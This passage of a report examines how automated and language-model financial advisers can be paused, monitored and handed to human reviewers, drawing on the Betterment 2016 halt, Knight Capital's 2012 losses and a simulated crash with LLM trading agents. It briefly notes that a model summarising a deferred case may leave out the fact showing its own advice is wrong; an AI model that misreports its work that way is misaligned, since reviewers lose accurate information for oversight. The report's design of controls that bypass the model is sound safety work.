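Automated financial advisers can also use an independent monitor, provided that it doesn't depend on the same data or assumptions as the adviser. Air France 447 had three airspeed probes, but they were of the same type and iced over at almost the same time. Two price feeds from one supplier could also fail together. The flight's stall warning also shows that a monitor should report missing data as a fault. If a spread monitor loses its quotes and stops signalling, the adviser should not treat the lack of a warning as permission to trade.

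Waymo's new alert suggests another monitor that needs very few resources, a count of the cases an adviser defers each minute. This count can show that something has changed across the market, even if each deferral looks reasonable. It works only if the adviser already defers cases for good reasons, and it would miss a failure in which the adviser's confidence stays high.

The simple fallbacks used in aircraft and cars would only partly work for financial advisers. A rule against sending new orders is much easier to verify than a language model that chooses trades, and an independent program can enforce it. But nobody can calculate the price at which a fund will find buyers in a crash, the way engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance. Suppose a firm promises to limit a client's loss to 10% by selling the stocks if they fall that far. If they close 8% down and open the next morning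 20% down, the fallback can follow its rule and the firm will still break its promise. Run-time assurance can therefore guarantee what an adviser does, such as never placing an order above $1,000, but not what happens to the client's wealth.

In the Airbus sequence, the aircraft drops protections and leaves more authority to the pilots, who are already in the cockpit. An automated adviser usually has nobody watching each account, so it should probably restrict its own trading first and keep its protections, such as limits on order size, for as long as it trades.

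Regulation 157 also specifies what the car does if the driver never responds. That principle is useful in finance, although the regulation's ten seconds have no particular meaning there. Waymo's cars had a default too, which was to wait, but waiting was a poor choice in the middle of an intersection. An automated adviser needs a suitable default for every case it defers, because the client may be asleep and the reviewer may have hundreds of other cases to handle first. A rebalancing trade can often wait an hour without much harm, which is rarely true of decisions in an aircraft or a moving car.

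### Stopping does not remove an investor's risk

The minimal risk condition has no good equivalent in investing. A car parked off the road can no longer hit anything, but an investor who stops trading still owns the same stocks and bonds, and their prices keep changing.

Suppose stocks have fallen 20%, and one of the invented adviser's clients now has $4,800 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds. The adviser pauses before making the rebalancing trade, which would move $480 from bonds to stocks. If stocks then fall another 10% and bonds hold steady, the client loses $480. If the trade had gone through, she would have had $5,280 in stocks and lost $528. The pause saves her $48, or about 9% of the $528 loss. If stocks instead rise 10%, the pause costs her $48.

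Selling everything would protect the client from a further fall in prices, but it would be a large trade in the same conditions that made the adviser unreliable. It might also create a tax bill, and she would miss any recovery.

Stopping is even more dangerous for some positions. A client who has sold a share short loses money as its price rises, with no upper limit, so the loss could keep growing if the adviser stopped managing the position. A general halt could also harm a client by blocking a withdrawal she needs for a house purchase on Friday.

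An automated adviser is more like an aircraft than a car because it can stop making new decisions but can't take the client out of the market without making another. The firm therefore has to choose a fallback mode by comparing the risks of trading with those of leaving each portfolio as it is.

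## Pausing automated trades and choosing a fallback

An automated adviser does several jobs for each client, and the firm can stop some while the others continue. The firm should choose which to stop based on what has gone wrong and what the client may lose during the pause.

### What each pause does to the client

| Paused action | Effect on the client |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing | She keeps whatever mix of stocks and bonds the market has left her with. |
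| Investing deposits | Her new money stays in cash and misses any gain or loss. |
| Tax-loss harvesting | She may lose the tax benefit if prices recover or the tax year ends. |
| Changing the target mix | She keeps the old mix, which helps if she was panicking and harms her if she has lost her job. |
| Trades she requests | She can't act on her own judgement. |
| Withdrawals | She may be unable to pay a bill. |

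The effect of pausing rebalancing depends on which way the market has moved. After a fall, the hypothetical adviser's clients have a smaller share of their money in stocks than they chose, so a pause leaves them with less risk than planned. After a 25% rise, stocks make up 65% of each account, and a pause leaves clients more exposed to a crash than they agreed to be.

### Four fallback modes

The mildest fallback is to make smaller trades. The invented adviser might move a quarter of the usual amount, $120 an account instead of $480, which cuts its total stock purchases from $48 million to $12 million. This helps when few shares are on offer near the current price. It doesn't correct a wrong price, and it reduces the damage from a bad rule without fixing the rule.

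In the next mode, the adviser calculates each trade but waits for the client to approve it. This suits times when the firm trusts the recommendation but doubts that it can trade at a fair price. It is a poor choice when the firm doubts the model, because clients tend to accept what the software suggests. Many clients won't reply, so their trades are in effect paused.

If the model is the problem, the firm can limit the adviser to transactions that clients request. The software does not start or recommend trades, but it still processes withdrawals and sales. Before a trade, it can show the client the current cost of trading and use limit orders to cap that cost.

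A full halt stops all new orders and suits a failure of the price data or the order system. The firm should also cancel orders already waiting at the exchange, since they could still go through after the halt. During the halt, the firm can still update its records and pay out cash that clients already hold.

The firm need not go through these modes in order. A wide spread may require only smaller trades, while a broken price feed justifies an immediate full halt. A separate program should enforce the mode, as in run-time assurance for aircraft, because the adviser's own software may have failed.

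### The cost of waiting

Suppose one of the adviser's larger clients had $100,000 before stocks fell 20%. She now holds $48,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and rebalancing would move $4,800 from bonds to stocks. The half-spread, which is the gap between the midpoint and the price she actually gets, is 0.5% for both funds. The two trades therefore cost her

2 × 0.5% × $4,800 = $48

A 10% move in stocks during a pause would gain or lose her $480.

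Waiting could either gain or lose her $480, so its average cost depends on how much more stocks return than bonds. If that is 5% a year, a day's delay costs her about $1 on average, and the $48 saving would cover a pause of about ten weeks. Waiting is therefore clearly worthwhile on average when spreads are likely to return to normal by tomorrow. Expected returns may be higher after a crash, which would shorten the ten weeks. If the alarm was false and spreads were never wide, the pause saves nothing.

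The client can't judge the decision by its result. With daily volatility of 4%, waiting a day typically gains or loses her about $192, four times the $48. The firm can't average this out across its 100,000 accounts either, because they all miss the same market move.

At the same spread, the right choice differs for other actions. If the client deposits another $10,000, a 10% rise in stocks during a pause would cost her $600 on the $6,000 meant for stocks, more than she would miss by not rebalancing her entire portfolio. Now suppose she paid $60,000 for the stocks now worth $48,000. At a 15% tax rate, harvesting the $12,000 loss would save her $1,800 if she has gains to set against it, while selling the fund and buying a similar one would cost $480. Harvesting is worth doing at once here, although it is usually the easiest job to postpone. If stocks recovered 10% during a pause, the tax benefit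 would shrink by $720.

### Betterment's halt in 2016

On 23 June 2016, Britain voted to leave the European Union, and American stock futures fell overnight. Betterment, which then managed nearly $5 billion, already avoided trading in the first half-hour of each trading day. The morning after the vote, it extended that wait until about 11:45, according to Financial Planning's *After trading halt, Betterment suffers its own Brexit shock*. The halt covered its retail clients and the independent advisers who used its platform.

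Betterment's spokesman, Joe Ziemer, told ThinkAdvisor (*Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote*, 2016) that staff had watched the spreads on the firm's funds, short-term price behaviour and the orders waiting in the market. They had also waited for market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, to return. He said that trading resumed once spreads were acceptable, and that the daily half-hour wait had kept clients out of a brief crash in August 2015. The firm argued that it should not trade for clients in such conditions because, as a fiduciary, it had a legal duty to act in their interest.

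Betterment emailed advisers that morning but not retail clients. ThinkAdvisor reported that the email went to "clients", probably meaning the advisers. Ziemer said retail clients were not emailed because they rely on the firm to make day-to-day decisions. Betterment's chief executive, Jon Stein, later accepted that the firm needed to do better, according to CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016).

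When Betterment halted trading after the Brexit vote, several rivals kept trading in the same market. Wealthfront described trading as orderly. At FutureAdvisor, human traders watched the algorithm's recommendations, as they did every day. Mike Sha, the chief executive of SigFig, argued in InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016) that a firm should halt trading when its trades are not executing properly, not just because prices have fallen.

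Critics objected most to the length of the halt and the lack of stated rules. Michael Kitces, whose network of advisers worked with Betterment, pointed out that most of the fall came in the first half-hour, when the firm would not have traded anyway. A reader of RIABiz's *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge 'trading blindly into extraordinary volatility'* made the same point about fund prices and calculated that people who sold after noon got less on average. CFA Institute noted that the client agreement let the firm limit access in volatile markets but set no conditions for starting or ending a halt. It also found no earlier suspension, even on days that may have been more volatile.

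Pamela Horack, an adviser who used the platform, defended the decision as a good move for long-term investors. Aaron Klein, who ran a risk-analysis company, thought it was defensible for retail clients but not for advisers, who had hired Betterment to carry out their own decisions. In CFA Institute's poll of 644 newsletter readers, 66% opposed ever limiting clients' trades without their permission.

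None of these accounts includes the spreads that Betterment saw between 10:00 and 11:45, so we can't tell whether the halt saved its clients money. The signals Betterment describes were sensible. Its fallback is harder to defend, because it stopped trades that clients and advisers had requested as well as those the software had generated. Pausing only the automated trades and notifying everyone would have met most of the objections.

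### Knight Capital's missing stop

Betterment's halt may have been unnecessary, but Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no way to halt trading when its order software ran out of control for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, set out the causes in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

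A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer checked whether it had already filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. If these built up evenly in that account, they passed $2 million in about a second, and an automatic limit could have stopped the orders then.

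Knight also missed a warning before the market opened. An internal system sent 97 emails that identified the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Later, staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

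Market monitors would have been little help to Knight, because the fault was in its own software. A better check compares the orders going out with the orders that should exist. The invented adviser should never send more than one rebalancing purchase per account in a day, so a separate program could refuse any second purchase and stop all orders if the total passed $48 million. This check has to run immediately before orders leave the firm, because Knight's fault occurred after the points where it had checks. A stop only prevents new trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought.

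### Halts that bypass the language model

A language-model adviser may stop too slowly if the model itself has to decide when to stop. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. In one popular design, TradingAgents, several agents discuss each decision, and even the fastest version took more than four minutes per decision. At Knight's rate of loss, that delay would cost over $40 million.

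The researchers also inspected the seven designs with published code and found that none enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacked the risk agent and the loss limit that its paper describes. These are research prototypes, and none of the published code can send an order to a broker, so a firm that used one would have to build that part and could add limits there. The review therefore doesn't show that commercial services lack such controls. Published tests are also a poor guide to how agents would cope with wide spreads. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Trading* that only 47 of 80 studies that tested complete trading agents stated their transaction costs.

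### A simulated crash

Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in a single stock to estimate how much harm the missing controls might cause. They recorded the trading decisions of three language models in various market conditions, then created agents that made each decision as often as the models had. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. An outside seller then sold enough shares to push the price down 9.2%.

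The study tested two controls that don't use the model. The first freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The second stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that sold most readily when prices fell.

| Setting | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% |
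| 400 agents, no controls | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, each deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| 400 agents with the order freeze | 9.2% |
| 400 agents with the loss limit | 9.2% |

Either control removed the agents' effect. A faster model made the crash worse, because the agents sold sooner into a falling market. The other two models did much less damage. The price fell 10.8% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.6 Luna made no difference because it didn't trade on price changes alone.

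The loss limit worked because it stopped the agents without selling their shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past the 3% threshold. A firm whose fallback is to sell could therefore cause the loss it wants to prevent.

In another test, the agents received a false news report. They usually sold without confirming it, and their selling crashed the simulated market in every run with 400 agents. The order freeze limited the average fall to about 1% because it reacts to prices, regardless of how the models interpret the news.

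The freeze also caused false alarms. In a calm hour, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, which halted the Gemini agents for about 24 minutes. A less sensitive threshold reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 and, together with the loss limit, still kept the falls close to the level without agents.

The simulation probably overstates the danger in some respects. Each agent sold its entire holding in one order, and all worked to the same four-minute cycle. When their cycles varied from one to ten minutes, the fall was 13.3% instead of 17.3%. The controls worked in all 15 variations of the market, but the researchers had designed both the market and the controls. The case for a freeze is also weaker for the invented adviser, whose rule buys stocks after a fall, because a freeze would block purchases that might have steadied the price.

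### Why exchange pauses are not enough

Exchanges also pause trading. In the United States, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is after 3:25 pm. At 20%, trading ends for the day, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). The invented adviser's rebalancing rule triggers when stocks have fallen 18.5%, if bonds hold steady, so in a one-day crash it would start buying stocks just before the 20% halt.

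Another rule, the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, covers individual stocks and funds. For large stocks and many exchange-traded funds, it prevents trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in the security stops for five minutes, and the exchange can extend the pause by another five.

This pause never started in 300 simulated runs with the false news report, although the price fell by about 8%. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the limit fell along with the price. For example, if a fund falls steadily from $100 to $94 in four minutes, the average ends at about $97.60 and the lower limit at about $93, so trading continues. A sudden drop to $94 would have hit the original limit of $95. Real pauses might start slightly sooner than the simulated ones,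 because the LULD Plan updates its average only when it has changed by at least 1%. When an outside seller started the crash, trading paused about twice per run, but the DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

Exchange pauses can also start too often. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 on the morning of 24 August 2015, including 1,058 in exchange-traded products, the kind of investment robo-advisers hold. Regulators later changed how the rule sets its first average of the day when a security has no opening auction trade. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that this change reduced pauses by more than 75%, so a small detail of a trigger can matter as much as its threshold.

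If an exchange pauses trading in only one of the adviser's funds, the pause could leave a client in cash halfway through rebalancing. The software should check that the fund it is selling and the fund it is buying are both trading before it sends either order, and keep the orders small enough that an interrupted trade does little harm.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

Suppose the hypothetical adviser pauses trades when the stock fund's spread is above 0.2% and restarts them when it is below. If successive readings are 0.22%, 0.18%, 0.23% and 0.17%, the adviser pauses and restarts twice. Engineers avoid this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for the two decisions. The adviser might pause above 0.2% and restart only after the spread has stayed below 0.1% for 30 minutes. With the same four readings, it would pause once and stay paused.

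The disadvantage is a longer pause. If the spread settles at 0.15% for a week, the adviser stays paused, even though the client's $4,800 rebalancing would now cost about $7. The firm should set a time, perhaps the end of the first day, when a person must decide whether to continue the pause.

The evidence for restarting should match the reason for stopping. If a firm stopped because its model was ranking stocks badly, it needs new results from the model before it resumes, which it can collect by recording what the model would have done during the pause. Narrow spreads don't show that the rankings have improved. Sanderink's stock-ranking gate used such results, but it applied the same threshold to stopping and restarting, and it kept the portfolio out of the market on almost half of all days.

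Software should be able to stop trading by itself, but a person should approve the restart, because a mistaken restart may send thousands of orders before anyone corrects it, while a mistaken stop can usually wait an hour. For language-model agents, Wang and Saxena recommend saving the state of the model and its memory when trading stops, then replaying the day with clean data to find out which inputs caused its errors. They also suggest resuming with less borrowing and stricter confirmation of signals. They didn't test these recovery steps in their simulation.

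### Restarting in stages

Once the software has recalculated the paused orders, the accounts may no longer need any trades. The 20% fall put the invented adviser's accounts only just outside the band, so a recovery of just 2% in stocks during the pause would bring them back inside.

If the trades are still necessary, the firm can resume the most urgent ones first. It would process withdrawals and sales that clients have requested, then new deposits, then rebalancing. Tax-loss harvesting would normally come last, except near the end of the tax year or when a large loss might soon disappear.

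Rebalancing can then restart with a small test. The adviser might trade for 1,000 randomly chosen accounts, buying $480,000 of stock in total, and compare the prices it gets with those it expected. If the costs are acceptable, it could release the rest in batches of about $2.4 million every ten minutes, with an automatic limit on the total. Betterment did not describe restarting in stages in 2016. Ziemer said the company processed all outstanding transactions once trading resumed.

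Releasing $48 million this way takes just over three hours. At a daily volatility of 4%, stocks typically move about 2.8% in that time, so the last client's $480 purchase could easily be $13 better or worse than the first client's. The firm can avoid this difference by combining the orders and giving every client the same average price.

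## Handing decisions to human reviewers

Some decisions can't wait until an automated adviser restarts. A client may lose her job on the day the firm pauses rebalancing, or a tax-loss sale may be worth nothing after the market closes. Someone at the firm has to decide these cases, and needs the facts, authority and time to do so.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Suppose the client in the last section whose rebalancing would move $4,800 from bonds to stocks has also lost her job. The software defers her case and sends a reviewer this record:

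| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Sell $4,800 of the bond fund and buy $4,800 of the stock fund. |
| Reason for deferral | Both funds have a spread of 1%, above the 0.2% limit. The client reported on Monday that she had lost her job. |
| Client facts | Aged 41, with a 60/40 target and enough cash for two months. Severance pay: unknown. |
| State of the market | Stocks are down 20%. Prices are less than a minute old. The trades would cost about $48, compared with $1 normally. |
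| Deadline | 3:30 pm today |
| If nobody answers | No trade. The software recalculates tomorrow morning. |

The reviewer uses the reason for deferral to decide what to check. If the reason is vague, like the "further review" request that Llama wrote in the Santander experiment, the reviewer has to find the problem unaided. Marking the severance pay as unknown also helps, because the reviewer can then ask the client about it. Code should fill in these fields directly from the firm's data, because a language model summarising the case may leave out the fact that shows its own advice is wrong.

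A reviewer's deadline should depend on how hard the action is to undo. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, ties the time allowed for a human response to the action's "reversibility window", the period in which someone can still undo it. The client could reverse her $4,800 trade tomorrow for about $48 plus any change in prices. A pension transfer may be impossible to reverse, so a reviewer has to approve it before the firm sends it.

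### Who can decide what

A deferred case may raise questions about the client, the investment rule, the order or the firm's duties, and different staff are qualified to answer them. The invented adviser's firm might divide the decisions like this:

| Role | Can decide | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Client adviser | Whether a trade suits one client, given her job, debts and plans | Changes to a rule that affects other clients |
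| Portfolio manager | Whether a rule or fund still makes sense for a group of accounts | Exceptions for one client's circumstances |
| Trading desk | When and how to place an order, and whether the price is acceptable | Whether the client should own the investment |
| Compliance officer | Whether to block an action that breaches the firm's duties or limits | The choice of a replacement trade |

The compliance officer doesn't choose the replacement because she would then be checking her own decision.

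The case of the client who lost her job needs to go to a client adviser before the trading desk. If she will have to live on her savings, she probably shouldn't buy stocks at all, so the desk would have no order to place. If the software sent the case to both at once, the desk might work on a trade that the adviser was about to cancel.

Any of the four should be able to stop automated trading, but restarting it should require both the portfolio manager and the compliance officer. A lending example in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives more power to one person, a loan officer or risk manager who approves or overrides each recommendation, allows for circumstances such as a recent job change, and can pause the AI if it shows systematic bias. Spotting such bias is harder with 100,000 accounts, because a client adviser who sees seven cases a day is unlikely to notice a pattern across all of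 them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for people overseeing a system. People "in the loop" approve each decision, people "on the loop" step in when something unusual happens, and people "over the loop" set objectives and review overall results. A firm needs all three during a shock. It also needs one named person in charge of the review queue, because firms typically split accountability for an AI system between departments such as technology, operations, compliance and risk, according to a Mondaq article written by lawyers.

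### Thirty reviewers and 5,000 cases

The five-minute checks assumed earlier leave reviewers no time to telephone a client. Suppose instead that each case takes 15 minutes and the firm has 30 reviewers, each working seven hours a day. Each reviewer can then clear 28 cases a day, and the team can clear 840.

On a normal day, the adviser defers 0.2% of its 100,000 accounts. That is 200 cases, less than a quarter of what the team can handle. If a shock raises the share to 5%, there are 5,000 cases, or six days of work before any new ones arrive. With new arrivals, the time to clear the backlog is

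days = backlog / (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

If 500 new cases arrive each day, the backlog shrinks by 340 a day and clears in about 15 days, but it never clears if 840 or more arrive each day.

Asking reviewers to hurry may not help. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that a review queue is stable only if the total demand for people's attention stays below capacity, and this demand includes the work of correcting errors that reviewers miss. Suppose each missed error takes an hour to correct. With 15-minute reviews and a 2% error rate, the average case takes 16.2 minutes, including corrections. If reviewers halve their time and their error rate rises to 15%, the average case takes 16.5 minutes. The team appears to clear twice as many cases a day, but it actually handles slightly fewer once corrections are counted.

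A firm can use its own records to find a safe workload for reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends plotting reviewers' daily workload against their error rates for each type of task, then capping the workload below the point where errors start to rise. The cap might be 60 a day for simple address checks and ten for pension transfers.

Delays can also build up behind one specialist while the rest of the team has time to spare. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average wait is

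wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If one compliance officer handles all the pension transfers and is busy half the time, a 15-minute case waits 15 minutes on average. If she is busy 90% of the time, it waits two and a quarter hours. Training a second person to approve these transfers may therefore help more than adding several general reviewers.

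### Ways to clear the backlog

Extra staff alone would struggle to keep up with the surge. Fifteen trained reserves would raise capacity to 1,260 cases a day and cut the time needed to clear all 5,000 cases from six days to four. Clearing them in one day would take 179 reviewers, about six times the normal team, and most of them would have nothing to review for the rest of the year.

Group decisions save much more time when many cases have the same cause. Suppose the software deferred 4,200 of the 5,000 accounts only because of the bond fund's spread. The portfolio manager and a second approver can decide for all of them at once whether to wait for a better price, and the other 800 cases can be reviewed within a day. The saving depends on labelling each case with why it was deferred, so that the software can separate out clients such as the one who lost her job.

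Ranking cases for review by expected saving, as described earlier, ignores deadlines. Suppose it is 3:30 pm on the last trading day of the tax year, and a reviewer has time for two more cases, one of them before the market closes. A pension transfer has an expected saving of $615 and can wait until Friday. Two tax-loss sales, with expected savings of $300 and $120, must happen before the close. The ranking puts the transfer first, so the reviewer misses both sales and saves an expected $615. Reviewing the $300 sale first and the transfer afterwards would raise the expected saving to $915.

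When every case takes the same time, the software gets the highest total saving by considering cases in order of expected saving, largest first. It schedules each case only if that case and all those already scheduled can still meet their deadlines. The $120 sale doesn't fit, so it gets the default action.

For cases that reach their deadline without an answer, the invented adviser might use these defaults:

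| Deferred case | Default at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Unusual withdrawal | Pay it, unless the firm suspects fraud. |
| Rebalancing trade | Don't trade, and recalculate the next day. |
| New deposit | Hold it in cash for one day, then invest it in small orders if prices are reliable. |
| Tax-loss sale | Skip it. |
| Request for a safer long-term mix | Keep the old mix and ask the client to confirm. |
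| Pension transfer | Don't transfer. |

Most of these defaults leave things as they are, which is usually the easiest choice to correct. Withdrawals are the main exception. In a surge, thousands of clients may get the same default at once, which amounts to a decision about the whole group that nobody made that day. The portfolio manager and compliance officer should therefore approve the defaults in advance and have the power to change them during a shock.

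Of these remedies, group decisions remove the most work, and triage makes the best use of the remaining time. Standby reviewers help with cases that need individual attention. Defaults limit the damage from delay, but a firm that relies on them for most cases has stopped reviewing its adviser's decisions.

### How well reviewers judge

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of right ones that they don't. Automation bias, the tendency to trust software too readily, increases over-reliance, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust it, increases under-reliance.

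The experiment with the setting closest to a financial firm's review team found more algorithm aversion than automation bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

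A third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest saw a model's grades for each applicant. Most of those who saw the grades would have earned significantly more by always following the model. But even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the professionals who decided alone. The researchers built and checked the model on the same 528 applicants, so its advice may have looked better than it would for new applicants.

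One version of the model used gender and nationality in its grades, and it shifted choices against women and Italians. The professionals followed this version as readily as one that ignored both characteristics. Reviewers can therefore reject a lot of a model's good advice and still be influenced by its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the model and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

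Other experiments found that people gave software too much weight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one by Green and Chen (2019), in which people assessed defendants before trial. Seeing an algorithm's risk score didn't make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

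Clients who approve their own trades also give the advice considerable weight. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a spring 2024 experiment in which 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, and could revise their first choice. Both models had received identical information.

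After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, making about half of the suggested adjustment on average. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their return relative to that risk. If a faulty model recommends too many stocks, asking clients to approve its trades will therefore remove only part of the error.

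In high-stakes cases, a firm could have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the software's proposal. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, participants chose a portfolio before seeing advice and continued to give their own choice considerable weight afterwards. However, the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show whether choosing first made participants more independent.

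### When explanations mislead

Giving reviewers a full explanation of the software's reasoning can make some errors harder to find. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in which 8,860 British adults were asked to judge five lending decisions. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

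One group saw all the data available to the algorithm. A second saw only which factors had mattered. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw the combination and the exact decision rule. The table compares three of the groups.

| Measure | All data | Important factors | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a wrong data entry | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Found that the algorithm relied too much on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
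| Found that it ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 31% |
| Correct across all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| Confident of challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% |

Explaining the algorithm's logic made people more confident and less accurate. The researchers suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule but didn't ask whether the rule was sound. Similarly, someone reviewing the invented adviser who reads "stocks are at 54.5%, below the 55% limit, so buy $480" might check only the arithmetic, which is correct. During a crash he needs to ask whether the firm should follow the rule at all.

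The participants were members of the public, and trained reviewers may do better. But three of the five lending decisions were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who sees mostly sound recommendations may be less alert.

Written reasons from a language model have so far shown little effect on people's decisions. In *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime, and seeing a language model's analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. Choi and colleagues found that adding a short rationale made no detectable difference to how far people followed the recommended portfolio. A hand-off should probably use its limited space for facts the software may have missed, such as the client's job loss, instead of a longer account of the software's reasoning.

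Participants in the lending, hiring and pension experiments saw at most 12 cases or pairs, too few to measure alarm fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention after many false alarms. Alarm fatigue is still a real risk for a review team. Each of the invented adviser's reviewers sees about seven cases on a normal day. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, each reviewer sees a wrong one about every three days and may get used to clicking "approve". Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crediting Humans* that there is little empirical evidence about how human review works in practice.

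A firm can measure its reviewers' attention by adding cases with known errors to the queue, as *Flow-by-Flow* suggests. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 such cases, their true detection rate is probably between 72% and 88%. Comparing detection rates on quiet and busy days would show whether attention falls as the workload rises. The software must cancel these test cases after the review so that they never become real orders.

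### Human advisers in a crash

There is better evidence that human advisers help clients through a crash than that they make good trades during one. In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied a large American service from 2014 to 2018. Software managed the portfolios, and human advisers explained them to clients and gave support. The service assigned clients to advisers by workload, so the assignment was almost random.

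Some advisers kept more of their clients than others, especially after poor returns. These advisers had no significant effect on their clients' portfolios or returns. They held more meetings in normal times, while the less successful advisers became more active only after losses, when it was too late to stop clients from leaving. The researchers estimate that the ongoing benefit of a better adviser was worth as much to a client as an extra return of 0.3% a year.

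These clients were 64 years old and had about $758,000 in the service on average, so the results may not apply to someone with $10,000. Staying with a service is also not right for every client. But the study suggests that a person who calls a client for the first time during a crash will have limited influence.

Evidence from the 2020 crash is less direct. *The Value of Registered Investment Advisers During the COVID-19 Financial Market Crash* (2023) concluded from regulatory filings that American advisers had traded effectively. Those filings list holdings only at quarter-end, so they can't show what an adviser decided on the worst days in March. In an Australian stock-exchange survey reported by Money Management, 68% of investors with an adviser had changed their portfolios, compared with 52% of other investors. Those without an adviser were more likely to have moved into cash. But people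 who pay for advice may differ from others in wealth and experience, which could explain some of the gap.

Savers may get part of the benefit by delegating their investments in advance, without any human judgement during the crash. ThinkAdvisor's *Michael Finke* (2023) describes a study of American workplace pensions by Finke, David Blanchett and Jonathan Reuter. Savers who had left their investments to a professional, for example through a default fund that adjusts its mix of assets as they age, made fewer badly timed trades in March 2020. An automated adviser offers the same protection as long as its rules are working.

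Professionals' attitudes to risk can also change after a crash. *Risk-taking responses to crash experience* found that Chinese mutual fund managers took more risk after experiencing one. None of this research tested whether a portfolio manager can tell during a shock that an automated trade is wrong. The firm should therefore use its client advisers to find out what has changed in clients' lives and to prevent panic. Its portfolio managers should base group decisions on things they can check, such as trading costs, rather than on a forecast of tomorrow's prices.

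### What to tell clients during a pause

Clients need to know which services have stopped, which still work and whether they have to do anything. The invented adviser could send this notice:

> We stopped automatic rebalancing at 10:15 this morning because trading costs are about 50 times their usual level. Your account is 54.5% in stocks, below its 60% target, and we won't correct this during the pause. New deposits will stay in cash. You can still withdraw money or sell investments, but selling may cost more than usual. You don't need to do anything. We will update this message by 4 pm.

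In the notice, the firm tells clients that the pause affects their risk, but doesn't promise that prices will recover. It also gives a time for the next update, which should reduce calls from clients.

Betterment's head of behavioural finance told InvestmentNews that the company had tested contacting clients to calm them during market falls and found that it didn't work (*For robo-advisers, the next bear market will be a big test*, 2016). Clients were often more worried about something else, such as a presentation at work. The company preferred to show messages when clients logged in. Wealthfront showed clients good and bad reasons for changing their risk score when they logged in to change it. Fewer than 1% of its clients had lowered their scores after the market turmoil of August 2015.

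Some people avoid looking at their accounts when markets fall, so a login message won't reach everyone. The firm should email a pause notice to every affected client and telephone those whose cases need an urgent answer. When Betterment paused trading in 2016, it did not email a notice to its retail clients.

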